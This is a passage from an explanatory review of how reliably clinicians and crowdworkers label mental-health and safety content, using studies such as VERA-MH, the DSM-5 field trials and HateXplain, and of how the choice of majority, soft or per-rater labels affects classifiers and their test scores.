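| Follows AI boundaries | 0.74 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Confirms risk | 0.73 | 0.63–0.82 |
| Guides to human care | 0.63 | 0.52–0.73 |
| Detects potential risk | 0.55 | 0.37–0.70 |
| Supportive conversation | 0.45 | 0.27–0.62 |

The alphas for the five dimensions average 0.62, and only two exceed the study's threshold of 0.70. The overall alpha can exceed all five because it pools dimensions on which clinicians used the ratings in different proportions. If chatbots nearly always earned "best practice" on one dimension and "suboptimal" on another, raters who knew only this would agree very often, and their agreement would raise the pooled alpha. A team that trains a separate classifier for each kind of failure should use the separate figures.

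By contrast, the form's automatic "not relevant" ratings made little difference to the overall result. Two calculations, one that allowed for them and one that treated the ratings as an ordered scale, gave alphas between 0.76 and 0.81.

Some of the remaining disagreements were severe. In 27.5% of the 229 cases where two clinicians gave different ratings, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". Agreement did not improve with further practice. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90, even though the researchers gave the clinicians feedback after each set. The decline is small and could be due to chance, and Bentley and colleagues say they don't know whether agreement would have fallen further without the feedback.

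### Three psychiatrists and 20 posts

*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) reports much higher agreement without training. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels of severity, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt or imminent danger. Two other psychiatrists then applied the same written definitions to a random sample of 20 posts, and the first psychiatrist rated those posts again. The three pairs of raters had weighted kappas of 0.938, 0.938 and 0.957.

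Krishnan and colleagues left out practice rounds because they wanted to know whether clinicians could apply the definitions from the written text alone. One of the three psychiatrists had written the definitions, and they worried that a calibration session would teach the other two that psychiatrist's own interpretation. This is a good design for testing a label policy. However, the psychiatrist who wrote the definitions had also recruited the other two from the same hospital department, where the three may already have shared many habits.

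These kappas are quadratic-weighted. They penalize a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Each pair of raters disagreed on two or three of the 20 posts, always by one level. If those posts had the same mix of severity as the full set, an unweighted kappa would be about 0.86 for two disagreements and 0.79 for three. Those values are still high, but they are more relevant than the weighted 0.95 to a team that needs exact categories.

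Twenty posts are also too few to rule out serious disagreements. If two raters differed by more than one level on 14% of all posts, a sample of 20 would still have about a 5% chance of including no such disagreement. Automated methods in the same study performed worst on the second level, which covers passive suicidal thoughts. About a tenth of the posts are at that level, so the sample probably contained only about two of them. Krishnan and colleagues describe the check as evidence that other clinicians can understand the definitions, not as an estimate of reliability for the whole dataset, in which the other 496 labels come from one psychiatrist.

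### Agreement before and after a briefing

In an older before-and-after comparison, Pérez and Parapar's raters first labelled sentences about three symptoms, with an alpha of 0.32. After a meeting to resolve ambiguities, they labelled the same sentences again and reached 0.51. Over all 21 symptoms, alpha was 0.60.

The meeting probably helped, but the researchers also removed the "undecided" option for the second round, which gave raters one fewer way to disagree. The raters had also seen the sentences before and had just discussed the difficulties in rating them.

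The later rise to 0.60 shows that agreement held up on new symptoms, but it doesn't show that the raters were still improving, because the first three symptoms seem to have been harder than most. On those three, the psychologist matched the other two raters' consensus on 74% to 83% of sentences, compared with an average of 87.6% across all 21 symptoms. Pérez and Parapar do not report how well untrained raters would have agreed on the other 18.

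### Dropping raters and adding easy items

A team can also raise its agreement figure by removing raters who disagree, without changing how anybody rates. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots make users' decisions for them instead of helping them reflect. Seven reviewers with clinical training rated a set of responses, attended a calibration workshop and then rated a second set. Six moved closer to the experts' reference ratings, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh moved 0.9 points further away, and the researchers removed that reviewer from the final panel.

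The published figures for each reviewer make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Panel | Average match with the experts |
|---|---|
| All seven, before the workshop | 73.6% |
| All seven, after the workshop | 77.4% |
| The six who stayed, after the workshop | 78.8% |

Agreement was 5.2 points higher on the final panel than on the original one. Dropping one reviewer accounts for 1.4 of those points. The other 3.8 may come from the workshop, but the second set of responses could also have been easier, and no comparison group rated both sets without attending the workshop.

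VERA-MH selected its raters more heavily. Six counsellors and therapists began the training, and only the four who best matched the psychologists' reference ratings went on to the main study. Two of these four and one of the two psychologists then rated each conversation. The alpha of 0.77 therefore partly reflects the choice of raters who agreed with psychologists on the same panel. Bentley and colleagues do not report how much lower it would have been with all six.

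Dropping raters who apply a different standard can raise agreement substantially. Suppose four of six clinicians share one standard and the other two share a stricter one. Clinicians with the same standard agree on 90% of replies, and clinicians with different standards agree on 70%. Average agreement over all 15 pairs is 79%. If the team drops the two stricter clinicians, agreement rises to 90% without anyone changing a label. A new clinician from the same profession would have a one-in-three chance of holding the stricter standard, and would agree with the remaining panel on only about 83% of replies on average.

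Dropping a rater is reasonable if that person skimmed the conversations or ignored the policy. But disagreement with a reference rating does not show whether the rater did either of these or had a defensible reason to differ. A team should check a rater's explanations before removing them, and report agreement both with and without the removed raters.

The choice of items matters in the same way. Two raters who agree on 70% of a set of 100 difficult conversations, half of them unsafe, have a kappa of 0.40. Adding 100 plainly harmless messages that both raters call safe raises agreement to 85% and kappa to 0.60. Removing the conversations that raters found hardest has a similar effect. Neither change makes the labels on the remaining difficult conversations more reliable.

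### New raters and new conversations

A safety team usually needs training that works beyond the first group of raters, because clinicians leave and chatbots change. The best evidence that instructions help new raters comes from the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement. They assigned raters to the guidelines at random, so the gain did not depend on choosing people who already agreed. But the raters were identifying hate speech, and the experiment did not test whether clinicians would set aside their own views as readily. Krishnan and colleagues tested their definitions on clinicians who had not helped to write them, but those clinicians worked in one author's department.

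Agreement can also fall when the material changes. When Williams and colleagues tested the SCID, kappa for major depression was 0.64 among psychiatric patients but 0.42 among people recruited elsewhere. Part of that drop comes from the base rate, which fell from 31% to 4%. In VERA-MH, alpha was 0.81 for conversations with GPT-4o, 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.73 for Gemini 3. The confidence intervals overlap, but the researchers had noticed during practice that clinicians agreed less about chatbots that gave longer, more complicated replies. If newer chatbots write such replies, an alpha measured on an older model may overstate how well clinicians agree about a newer one.

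In Badawi and colleagues' study, the six reviewers who stayed for the second round raised their agreement with the experts by an average of 4.6 points. That round used different conversations from the first, so the reviewers had probably learned something more general than the answers to the practice items. The gain is modest, however, and it measures agreement with the people who wrote the scoring guide.

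Training in specific written criteria therefore probably raises agreement, at least on material like the practice items. It is still unclear how much of the gain would remain with unselected clinicians. To find out, a team could recruit clinicians from a different employer and keep all of them except any who plainly ignored the task. A random half would receive only the written policy, and the other half would also do the practice rounds. Both groups and the original raters would then label the same conversations with a recent chatbot. The difference in agreement between the two new groups would show how much the practice rounds add. If the trained newcomers agreed with the original raters about as often as those raters agreed with one another, the team could replace raters without changing what its labels mean.

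## How category design affects agreement, and why agreement is not accuracy

Training can do little to improve agreement on a category that raters can't tell apart from similar ones. The clinicians in the DSM-5 trial all had the same brief training, yet their kappas ranged from about 0 for one proposed diagnosis to 0.78 for another. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives some idea of which kinds of category raters can agree on.

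### Broad categories and squeezed ones

| Diagnosis | Relation to its neighbours | Kappa at each site | Combined kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | Merges several older diagnoses | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | Merges three older diagnoses | 0.66, 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | Lies between normal cognition and the major disorder | 0.76, 0.18 | 0.48 |
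| Alcohol use disorder | Merges abuse and dependence | 0.40 | – |
| Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder (children) | Overlaps with other disorders that involve outbursts | 0.49, 0.11, 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | Lies between depression and anxiety | 0.19, −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Nonsuicidal self-injury (children) | Borders on suicidal behaviour | −0.03 | – |

The two diagnoses with the highest kappas, dementia and autism spectrum disorder, each merged older categories. The autism diagnosis replaced autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and a residual category, so clinicians no longer had to choose among the three. But the trial did not report agreement on the older labels, so nobody knows how much the mergers helped. Dementia and autism may be easier to recognise than depression, and the diagnosis that merged alcohol abuse with dependence had a kappa of only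 0.40.

A merger can also change who is included in the category. At the Stanford clinic, 26% of patients had one of the three older autism diagnoses, but only 19% met the criteria for the merged diagnosis. Most of the patients who made up the difference received a new diagnosis, social communication disorder. A safety team that merges labels should check whether any items that had one of the old labels no longer fit the merged one.

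Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder was meant for patients with symptoms of both conditions, but clinicians could not reliably separate it from either. At UCLA, a patient who received the diagnosis from one clinician had about a 6% chance of receiving it from the other, compared with 10% for a patient who had not received it from the first. The developers had kept the old criteria for depression and created new diagnoses for the mixture, as *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* explains. Major depression and generalized anxiety also had low kappas, so the new category's boundary with each was unreliable.

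At UCLA, agreement on memory and thinking problems showed a similar contrast, with a kappa of 0.80 for the major disorder but 0.18 for the mild one. The mild disorder lies between "normal" and "major", so a clinician can err in either direction. Clinicians can still agree on a middle category, as they did at the Mayo Clinic, where kappa for the same mild disorder was 0.76. Regier and colleagues suggest adding a simple cognitive test to the diagnosis.

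Children with disruptive mood dysregulation disorder have frequent rages and remain irritable or angry between them, and that persistent mood is the main thing that separates the disorder from related ones. Kappa was 0.49 in Colorado, where most of the patients were on inpatient wards, and about 0.1 at two sites that mainly saw outpatients. Regier and colleagues suggest that the disorder is easier to recognise when it is severe and staff can watch a child over time. But clinicians also diagnosed it more often in Colorado, in 15% of patients compared with 5% and 8% at the other sites, and that difference could explain much of the gap in kappa even if clinicians were equally accurate everywhere. If they all recognised 78% of true cases and wrongly diagnosed 5% of other children, kappa would be 0.49 where they diagnosed 15% of patients and 0.29 where they diagnosed 8%. Where they diagnosed 5%,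 every diagnosis would be a mistake and kappa would be zero.

The figure for nonsuicidal self-injury also depends on how rare the diagnosis is. When clinicians diagnose 3% of patients, the lowest possible intraclass kappa is −0.03, which occurs if no patient receives the diagnosis from both clinicians. That is probably what happened. At another site kappa was 0.77, but there were so few cases that the confidence interval ran from 0.25 to 0.99. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well clinicians can distinguish self-cutting from suicidal behaviour, a distinction that safety policies often need to make too.

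Safety policies also have categories that fall between two others, such as "emotional distress", which lies between ordinary sadness and suicidal thoughts. Raters need a feature that identifies the middle category, such as a user's statement that they can't cope with daily tasks. With a definition like "worse than sadness but not suicidal", they have to guess where the category begins and ends.

### Several harms in one conversation

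Raters can also disagree because they follow different rules about how many labels to give. Later editions of the DSM removed much of DSM-III's hierarchy, so one clinician can now list four disorders for a patient when another records only PTSD for the same patient.

The second clinician in that example is still using a hierarchy, but a different one from DSM-III's, which ranked depression above PTSD. Without an official order, clinicians may each apply their own. Results from Houston fit this explanation. Of 39 patients sampled because of a possible mild traumatic brain injury, at least one clinician diagnosed PTSD in 37 but the brain injury in only 21, and kappa for the brain injury was 0.36. Regier and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, but they could by applying DSM-III's order to the recorded diagnoses and checking whether agreement rises.

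Kappa can fall to 0 even when two raters notice the same harms. Suppose they read 100 conversations about self-harm, 60 of which also encourage drug misuse. Rater A ticks every harm, while rater B ticks only the most serious one, self-harm. They agree on self-harm in every conversation but disagree on drug misuse in 60, and their kappa for drug misuse is 0.

A team can avoid this by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each harm and using software to assign the main label from a written order of priority. Both raters would then report the drug misuse, and the main label would be "self-harm" for both. This keeps the information that DSM-III's hierarchy lost. The extra questions take longer to answer, so a team may want to ask only about harms that would change what it does.

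### Severity scales

A yes-or-no label turns a small difference in judgement near the threshold into complete disagreement. *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology* (Markon and colleagues, 2011) combined 58 studies, covering 59,575 participants, and found that graded measures can be expected to be 15% more reliable and 37% more valid than yes-or-no ones. It found little evidence of exceptions for particular disorders or types of sample.

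*Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced* (Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger, 2022) shows the loss of reliability in one dataset. Parents of 288 children rated nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3, and again one to two weeks later.

| How the same answers were scored | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Sum of the nine ratings | ICC 0.83 |
| Number of symptoms rated 2 or 3 | ICC 0.74 |
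| Diagnosis of major depression, yes or no | Kappa 0.44 |

Lahey and colleagues warn that ICCs and kappas are not directly comparable. The kappa is also based on few cases. The published percentages imply that 26 children met the criteria the first time, 12 the second time and nine both times.

Even so, a drop of roughly this size is what a threshold should produce. If scores follow a bell curve and have a reliability of *r*, splitting them at the midpoint gives

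kappa = (2/π) × arcsin(*r*)

For *r* = 0.83, kappa is 0.62. It falls to about 0.53 with a threshold that only the top 7% of scores exceed. Reliability can therefore fall even if the parents are as consistent as before.

The same parents took part on both occasions, so a parent who applied a personal standard consistently counted as reliable. The graded self-ratings in the DSM-5 trial have the same weakness as a guide for safety teams. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*, Narrow and colleagues (2013) had patients rate their own symptoms on a five-point scale before each interview, and adults' answers generally had good to excellent reliability. The clinicians' ratings of suicide concern were less reliable in every age group, although both clinicians could see the patient's answers beforehand. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists also used five-point scales and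 still had ICCs of 0.30 or below. A graded scale preserves information about severity, but raters must also agree on what each level means.

Graded scores still need a threshold, and the data may not contain an obvious place to put it. Lahey, who helped set the DSM-IV thresholds for childhood behaviour disorders, describes looking for a point at which additional symptoms began to cause much more impairment. Impairment almost always rose in a straight line as symptoms increased, so the developers had to pick an arbitrary level of impairment as the threshold. Children just below a diagnostic threshold are often substantially distressed. A safety team that collects severity scores can give people just below its threshold a milder form of help.

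### A label for "not enough information"

Raters sometimes disagree because they must choose a category when the text doesn't support one. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) presents Safe-Psych, a benchmark of 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Two psychiatrists read each note and decided whether it contained enough information for a diagnosis. If it did, they gave the diagnosis and marked the earliest section sufficient to support it. If not, they recorded what was missing. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements without knowing who had given which answer.

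For 90.4% of notes, the two psychiatrists agreed on whether the information was sufficient. Kappa was 0.593, but Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.874. The two measures differ only in how they define chance agreement. If *p* is the share of "insufficient" answers on this two-way choice, chance agreement is 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) for kappa and 2*p*(1 − *p*) for AC1.

The two psychiatrists agreed that 81% of notes were sufficient and 9% were insufficient, and they disagreed on the other 10%. The average share rated insufficient, *p*, is therefore about 14%, which gives an expected chance agreement of 76% under kappa and 24% under AC1. AC1's figure is lower because it assumes that raters guess only on hard items, and that few items are hard when most ratings fall in one category.

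Presacan and colleagues prefer AC1 because it is more stable when one answer is much more common. But a safety team may care more about the rarer answer, and AC1 gives little information about agreement on it. When one psychiatrist called a note sufficient, the other agreed about 94% of the time, compared with only about 65% when one called it insufficient. Publishing those two percentages would be more useful than choosing between the coefficients.

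When both psychiatrists thought a note was sufficient, they gave the same diagnosis 79.9% of the time at the most detailed level, such as "moderate depressive episode". Agreement was 81.0% for the category above that ("depressive episode") and 89.5% for the broad group ("mood disorders"). They therefore disagreed on 20.1% of diagnoses at the most detailed level and 10.5% at the broad group level, so slightly more than half of their disagreements crossed from one group to another. Presacan and colleagues conclude that most disagreements were between related disorders, but these figures suggest a more even split.

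Agreement also varied by diagnosis. Both psychiatrists diagnosed moderate recurrent depression in 92% of the notes where at least one did. The equivalent figure was only 37% for "acute and transient psychotic disorder, unspecified" and 39% for another unspecified category, covering personality and behaviour problems with a physical cause. A safety policy's "other harm" category may produce similar disagreement, because raters differ in when they resort to it.

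The high agreement on depression contrasts with the DSM-5 trial's kappa of 0.28. Percentages and kappas aren't comparable, but the difference also has practical causes. Both Romanian psychiatrists read the same words, and many notes included depression test scores, grouped by severity. The researchers had also excluded patients whose admission and discharge diagnoses were inconsistent.

Safety raters could use an "insufficient" label in a similar way and state which fact is missing, such as whether a user who asks about a lethal dose is a nurse or is thinking of suicide. This would separate missing information from borderline cases, in which the rater knows the facts but can't decide how serious they are. The company would also learn what the chatbot could ask. Without such a label, a benchmark rewards confident guesses. Most of the AI models tested on Safe-Psych diagnosed more than 60% of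 the notes that the psychiatrists had judged insufficient, even when researchers told the models they could abstain.

### What a merger can hide

Percentage agreement can't fall when categories are merged, because two raters who chose the same detailed label also chose the same broad one. Kappa can rise or fall, because merging also raises the agreement expected by chance. Warrens (2010) proves in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* that for almost any table with three or more categories, merging some pair raises kappa and merging another pair lowers it.

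The proof divides how often raters confuse each pair of categories by how often they would confuse them by chance. For all pairs together, this ratio equals (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), or 1 minus kappa. It is a weighted average of the ratios for the individual pairs, so unless those ratios are all equal, some are above the average and some below. Merging a pair whose ratio is above the average raises kappa. In one of Warrens's examples, on the occupations of British fathers and sons, one series of mergers raises kappa from 0.18 to 0.41 and another lowers it to −0.28.

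Consider two raters who sort 100 conversations into "no suicide risk", "passive thoughts" (a wish to be dead without a plan) and "active plan":

| | B: no risk | B: passive thoughts | B: active plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no risk | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| A: passive thoughts | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| A: active plan | 1 | 9 | 11 |

The two raters agree on 72 conversations, and kappa is 0.53. If the team merges the last two categories into "suicide risk", the raters agree on 90 and kappa rises to 0.80. But in the 40 conversations where both raters see some risk, they agree on whether there is an active plan only 22 times, barely more than the 20 expected by chance. If the team instead merges "no risk" with "passive thoughts", so that the label shows only whether there is an active plan, kappa falls to 0.40.

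The appropriate response from the company can depend on this distinction. Krishnan and colleagues tied each level of their severity scale to a clinical response. Passive thoughts call for a supportive conversation, a safety plan and a follow-up appointment. Once a person considers a method or has access to one, clinicians should evaluate them promptly and try to restrict that access. An attempt, or immediate danger of one, is an emergency. The output of a classifier trained on the merged label couldn't show which of these responses was needed, however well the raters agreed.

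Krishnan and colleagues also found that broad categories can make a classifier look better than it is. OpenAI's moderation tool had an F1 of 0.860 when they grouped the four levels into low and high risk. Averaged over the four separate levels, its F1 was only 0.395, and it put 69 of the 123 third-level posts in the fourth level. Even with the broad categories, labeling every post high risk would score 0.79, because about 65% of the posts were high risk. The tool was built to flag content, not to grade severity, but a company that looked only at the broad score might use it for both.

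Merging two categories does less harm when both lead to the same response, but the team should still keep the detailed labels in case the response changes.

### Reliable labels can be wrong

A high kappa does not show that a label is valid. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which doctors can assess reliably but which does not identify a single disease. Influenza and malaria both cause fever but need different treatments. Similarly, raters could agree almost perfectly on whether a message mentions suicide, but the label would cover film reviews and condolences as well as messages from people in danger.

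Low reliability limits validity. Lane's *Measurement* explains the limit by treating each score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores, and the correlation between scores and true scores is its square root. Scores with a reliability of 0.81 can therefore correlate at most 0.90 with anything else.

The "true score" in this theory is only what the raters would say on average, which may differ from the truth. The full relationship is

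correlation with the truth = √reliability × correlation between the raters' average judgement and the truth

The last term is at most 1, which gives the limit. The limit also holds for yes-or-no labels, with intraclass kappa as the reliability, if the raters judge each item independently. Major depression had a kappa of 0.28 in the DSM-5 trial, so one clinician's diagnosis could correlate at most 0.53 with the patient's true condition.

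Adding raters of the same kind improves only the first term. Averaging ten clinicians' answers would raise the limit for depression to 0.89. Better evidence or a better definition can improve the second term.

In their reply to Spitzer and colleagues, Kraemer and the rest of the DSM-5 team argued that greater validity might be possible only with a small decrease in reliability. The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the label "mentions suicide" has a reliability of 0.90, but the raters' average judgement has a correlation of only 0.40 with whether the user needs urgent help. The label's correlation with that need is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. If raters instead judge directly whether the user needs urgent help, the label might have a reliability of only 0.50. But if their average judgement has a correlation of 0.80 with the truth, this label's correlation is 0.57, which makes it a better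 measure of urgent need despite its lower reliability.

The argument is sound but easy to misuse, because anyone can defend a poor kappa by claiming that the category is more valid. The DSM-5 reliability results can't support that claim, since agreement between two clinicians doesn't show whether either was right. Greater validity also doesn't always mean lower reliability. In Markon and colleagues' review, graded measures improved reliability by 15% and validity by 37%. Under the square-root rule, the gain in reliability would raise validity by only about 7%, so most of the gain in validity probably came from differences in severity that a yes-or-no label discards.

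### What could check a suicide-risk label

To test validity, a team needs evidence that doesn't come from the raters. For some harms this is fairly easy to get. For example, a toxicologist can check whether a dose in a chatbot's reply is dangerous. For suicide risk, the team must first decide whether the label describes the user's present state or predicts what the user will do.

A psychiatrist labeled each Reddit post in Krishnan and colleagues' benchmark without an interview, a history or any information about what happened to the writer. A classifier that scores well on the benchmark agrees with that psychiatrist's reading of the posts. Krishnan and colleagues distinguish this agreement from measuring suicide risk.

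A team could check a label for present risk by having a clinician who hasn't seen the label interview consenting users soon after the conversation. The label should match users' reports of suicidal thoughts and plans more closely than it matches general unhappiness. Otherwise it may only be measuring distress. The interview would be an imperfect standard, because clinicians' suicide ratings were among the less reliable measures in the DSM-5 trial. If the interview and the label each had a reliability of 0.50 and their errors were independent, the correlation between them could not exceed 0.50, even if both measured the same thing.

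Predicting an attempt is harder. Suppose that 1 in 200 users whose conversations reach human review will attempt suicide within a year, and that clinicians flag 80% of them and 20% of those who will not. The label would identify a group at much higher risk, since about 2% of flagged users would make an attempt, compared with 0.1% of the rest, but the other 98% of flagged users would not. In Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (2012), Kraemer described a rare diagnosis as a weak signal that even moderate noise can overwhelm, and said such diagnoses need biomarkers or other objective data.

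Real predictions may well be less accurate than those in this example. Krishnan and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinical instruments for predicting suicide risk had a poor balance between missed cases and false alarms, and added to clinicians' workload. Those findings concern formal instruments, so they don't show how well a clinician's own judgement of a chatbot conversation would predict an attempt.

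A correct label can also look wrong because an intervention worked. If a flag leads someone to call the user and the call prevents an attempt, the flag will look like a false alarm in the records. A team could reduce this problem by having clinicians who don't know the outcomes label old conversations that prompted no intervention, then comparing the labels with health records that users had agreed to share. The sample would need to be very large. With the rates in the example, 10,000 conversations from different users would include only about 50 from people who later made an attempt, and the clinicians would miss ten of those.

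If the label's purpose is to choose a response, a company could test more directly whether it does that well. Psychiatrists have long treated a shared response to treatment as evidence that a diagnosis is valid. The company could randomly assign users in each risk category to one of two replies that clinicians consider acceptable, and ask a few days later whether they had contacted a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. If the better reply for "passive thoughts" differed from the better reply for "active plan", the company would have a reason to keep the two labels separate and try to improve raters' agreement on them.

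## What each kind of label does to a classifier and its test score

Few safety teams can check their labels against what later happened to users, so most compare sets of labels by comparing the classifiers trained on them. The cleanest test is to train the same model several times on the same items, changing only the labels. Recent experiments of this kind covered hate speech, sexism and political argument, but not clinicians' ratings of chatbot replies. In these experiments, using majority, soft or per-rater labels mostly made little difference to the final score.

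### One model, three kinds of label

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) trained three versions of BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. One version learned from the majority labels, one from the vote shares and one from the separate ratings of 106 crowdworkers. The per-rater version classifies a new post by averaging its predictions for all 106 crowdworkers.

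| Result on about 1,900 test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-rater labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, split posts with the label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about a hate/offensive split | 71% | 65% | 50% |

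Soft labels left accuracy unchanged but made the model less confident in its mistakes. On split posts, the majority-trained model gave the "wrong" answer 42% of the time, and about seven in ten of those answers matched a dissenting rater's label.

The poor result for per-rater labels may come from how the model used them. It averaged 106 predictions, which defeats much of the purpose of modelling the raters separately. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest jury learning as a stronger test. They conclude that the problem must be fixed before training, for example by replacing the hate/offensive distinction with a graded scale of harm. That may be right, but they didn't test a redesigned scale, and the failure of three training methods is only weak evidence that a new scale would work.

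Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, ran a similar comparison on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. The researchers trained two Arabic language models on each kind of label. Average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for each class) was between 0.751 and 0.755 whichever kind of label they used.

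The average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes was 25 percentage points with majority labels, 24 with soft labels and 23.5 with per-rater labels. Compared with majority labels, soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' votes on split comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. A model can produce this pattern by becoming less certain about everything. For example, lowering a prediction from 0.95 to 0.85 brings it closer to a two-to-one split and further from a unanimous vote.

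The models learned little about which comments would divide people. Given one split and one unanimous comment, the best model placed the split one closer to 50–50 only 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for a simple model based on word frequencies and 50% for guessing. The low score may be partly due to the test, because some comments that three raters agreed on would have divided a larger panel.

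Bazaid and Zubiaga also prompted larger models without training them. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better when asked how many of three raters would call a comment sexist than when asked whether the comment was sexist (macro-F1 of 0.809 against 0.799 on the combined test set). Smaller Arabic models did poorly when asked for the number of raters. One of them, Fanar, gave a number above three for 958 of 1,347 comments.

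*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) reports a larger gain from soft labels. It uses 1,482 tweets to study the detection of enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, someone who refuses a COVID vaccine "because one day I want to have babies" leaves out the premise that vaccines cause infertility. Soft labels raised recall for enthymemes from 0.608 to 0.706.

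However, the test set had only 149 tweets. Judging from the published figures, the soft-label model found 36 of 51 implicit arguments instead of 31, and raised two more false alarms. When the researchers trained and tested on different portions of the other 1,333 tweets, recall fell from 0.671 to 0.648 with soft labels, while macro-F1 rose from 0.676 to 0.694. They changed the loss function along with the labels, and they call the result preliminary.

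Their soft labels came from the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which assumes that every item has one true label. Its probabilities estimate how likely each label is to be the true one, not what share of raters would choose it. Even a solid gain would therefore support weighting raters by their estimated accuracy as much as preserving disagreement.

Muscato and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained on soft labels outperformed models trained on majority labels. The newer results don't overturn that work, but they give a safety team with only three raters per item little reason to expect higher accuracy from soft labels.

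### What the test rewards

Measuring accuracy against majority labels favours classifiers trained on majority labels. Suppose two classifiers can't tell 100 replies apart. All three raters called 45 of the replies unsafe, and only one rater called each of the other 55 unsafe. The classifier trained on majority labels learns a probability of 0.45 and labels all 100 safe. The one trained on vote shares learns 0.63 and labels them all unsafe. Scored against majority labels, the first gets 55 right and the second gets 45. But 190 of the 300 votes were for "unsafe", so the second classifier agrees with 190 votes and the first with only 110.

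Scoring against vote shares has the opposite bias, because a classifier that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" can never match a two-to-one split. The choice of labels can also change rankings substantially. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that in a 2023 contest on detecting sexism in tweets, the team that ranked first against majority labels ranked between 14th and 16th against vote shares.

The Learning with Disagreements contest no longer scores entries against majority labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which 15 teams entered. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. None concerned safety, though the 2023 edition had included hate speech and misogyny. Teams could predict the share of votes for each label, the label each rater would choose, or both. At least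 two teams predicted individual raters' labels first and derived the vote shares from those, so developers don't have to choose between the two approaches.

The organisers also replaced cross-entropy, the scoring method in earlier editions, because it behaves in counterintuitive ways. For unordered labels, they add up the differences between the predicted and actual share of votes for each label. For graded scales, they use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a prediction would have to move along the scale to match the votes. If every clinician rates a reply "best practice", a model that predicts "suboptimal" is one step away, and one that predicts "high potential for harm" is two. Adding up the differences in shares would give both models the same score.

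A safety team that keeps the individual ratings for its test set can calculate all of these scores. If one training method does best only on the score that resembles its own training labels, the team has learned little about which classifier is better.

### Adjudicated labels

None of these experiments trained a model on adjudicated labels, so they can't show whether discussion or a senior reviewer would have produced a better classifier. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, although all their raters were AI models. They generated images near the boundaries of a written safety policy, and three model raters labelled each one. When the raters disagreed, they read one another's reasons and voted again. A jury of three stronger models settled any remaining disagreements.

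The researchers then put labelled images into the prompt of Gemini 3 Flash as examples. They tested it on 918 images that an older Gemini model had misclassified:

| Prompt | Unsafe images missed |
|---|---|
| No policy, no examples | 87.5% |
| Policy only | 41.3% |
| Policy and four examples from an ordinary pool | 29.7% |
| Policy and four examples from a pool chosen for disagreement | 24.5% |

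The policy made the biggest difference. The further gain from the disagreement pool may come from which images it contained rather than how the raters settled their labels. The researchers didn't test the same images with labels settled differently, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

A direct comparison would use one set of conversations and one set of independent ratings. Researchers would derive majority, soft and per-rater labels from those ratings, then create a fourth set by having adjudicators resolve the disagreements. They would train the same classifier on each set and test all four versions on conversations labelled by a different panel. That panel should have extra information, such as the rest of the user's conversation, so that its labels don't just repeat the same judgement.

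### The limit set by wrong test labels

To see how far wrong test labels can lower a score, suppose that there are two possible labels, that the classifier is right with probability *a* and the test label with probability *e*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = *ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)

Against a single expert who is right 85% of the time, a perfect classifier scores 85% and a classifier that is right 90% of the time scores 78%. Better test labels raise both scores:

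| Source of test labels | Accuracy of labels | Perfect classifier scores | 95% accurate classifier scores | 90% accurate classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 85% | 85% | 82% | 78% |
| Majority of three such experts | 94% | 94% | 90% | 85% |
| The same majority, with splits settled by a reviewer who is right 95% of the time | 98% | 98% | 93% | 88% |

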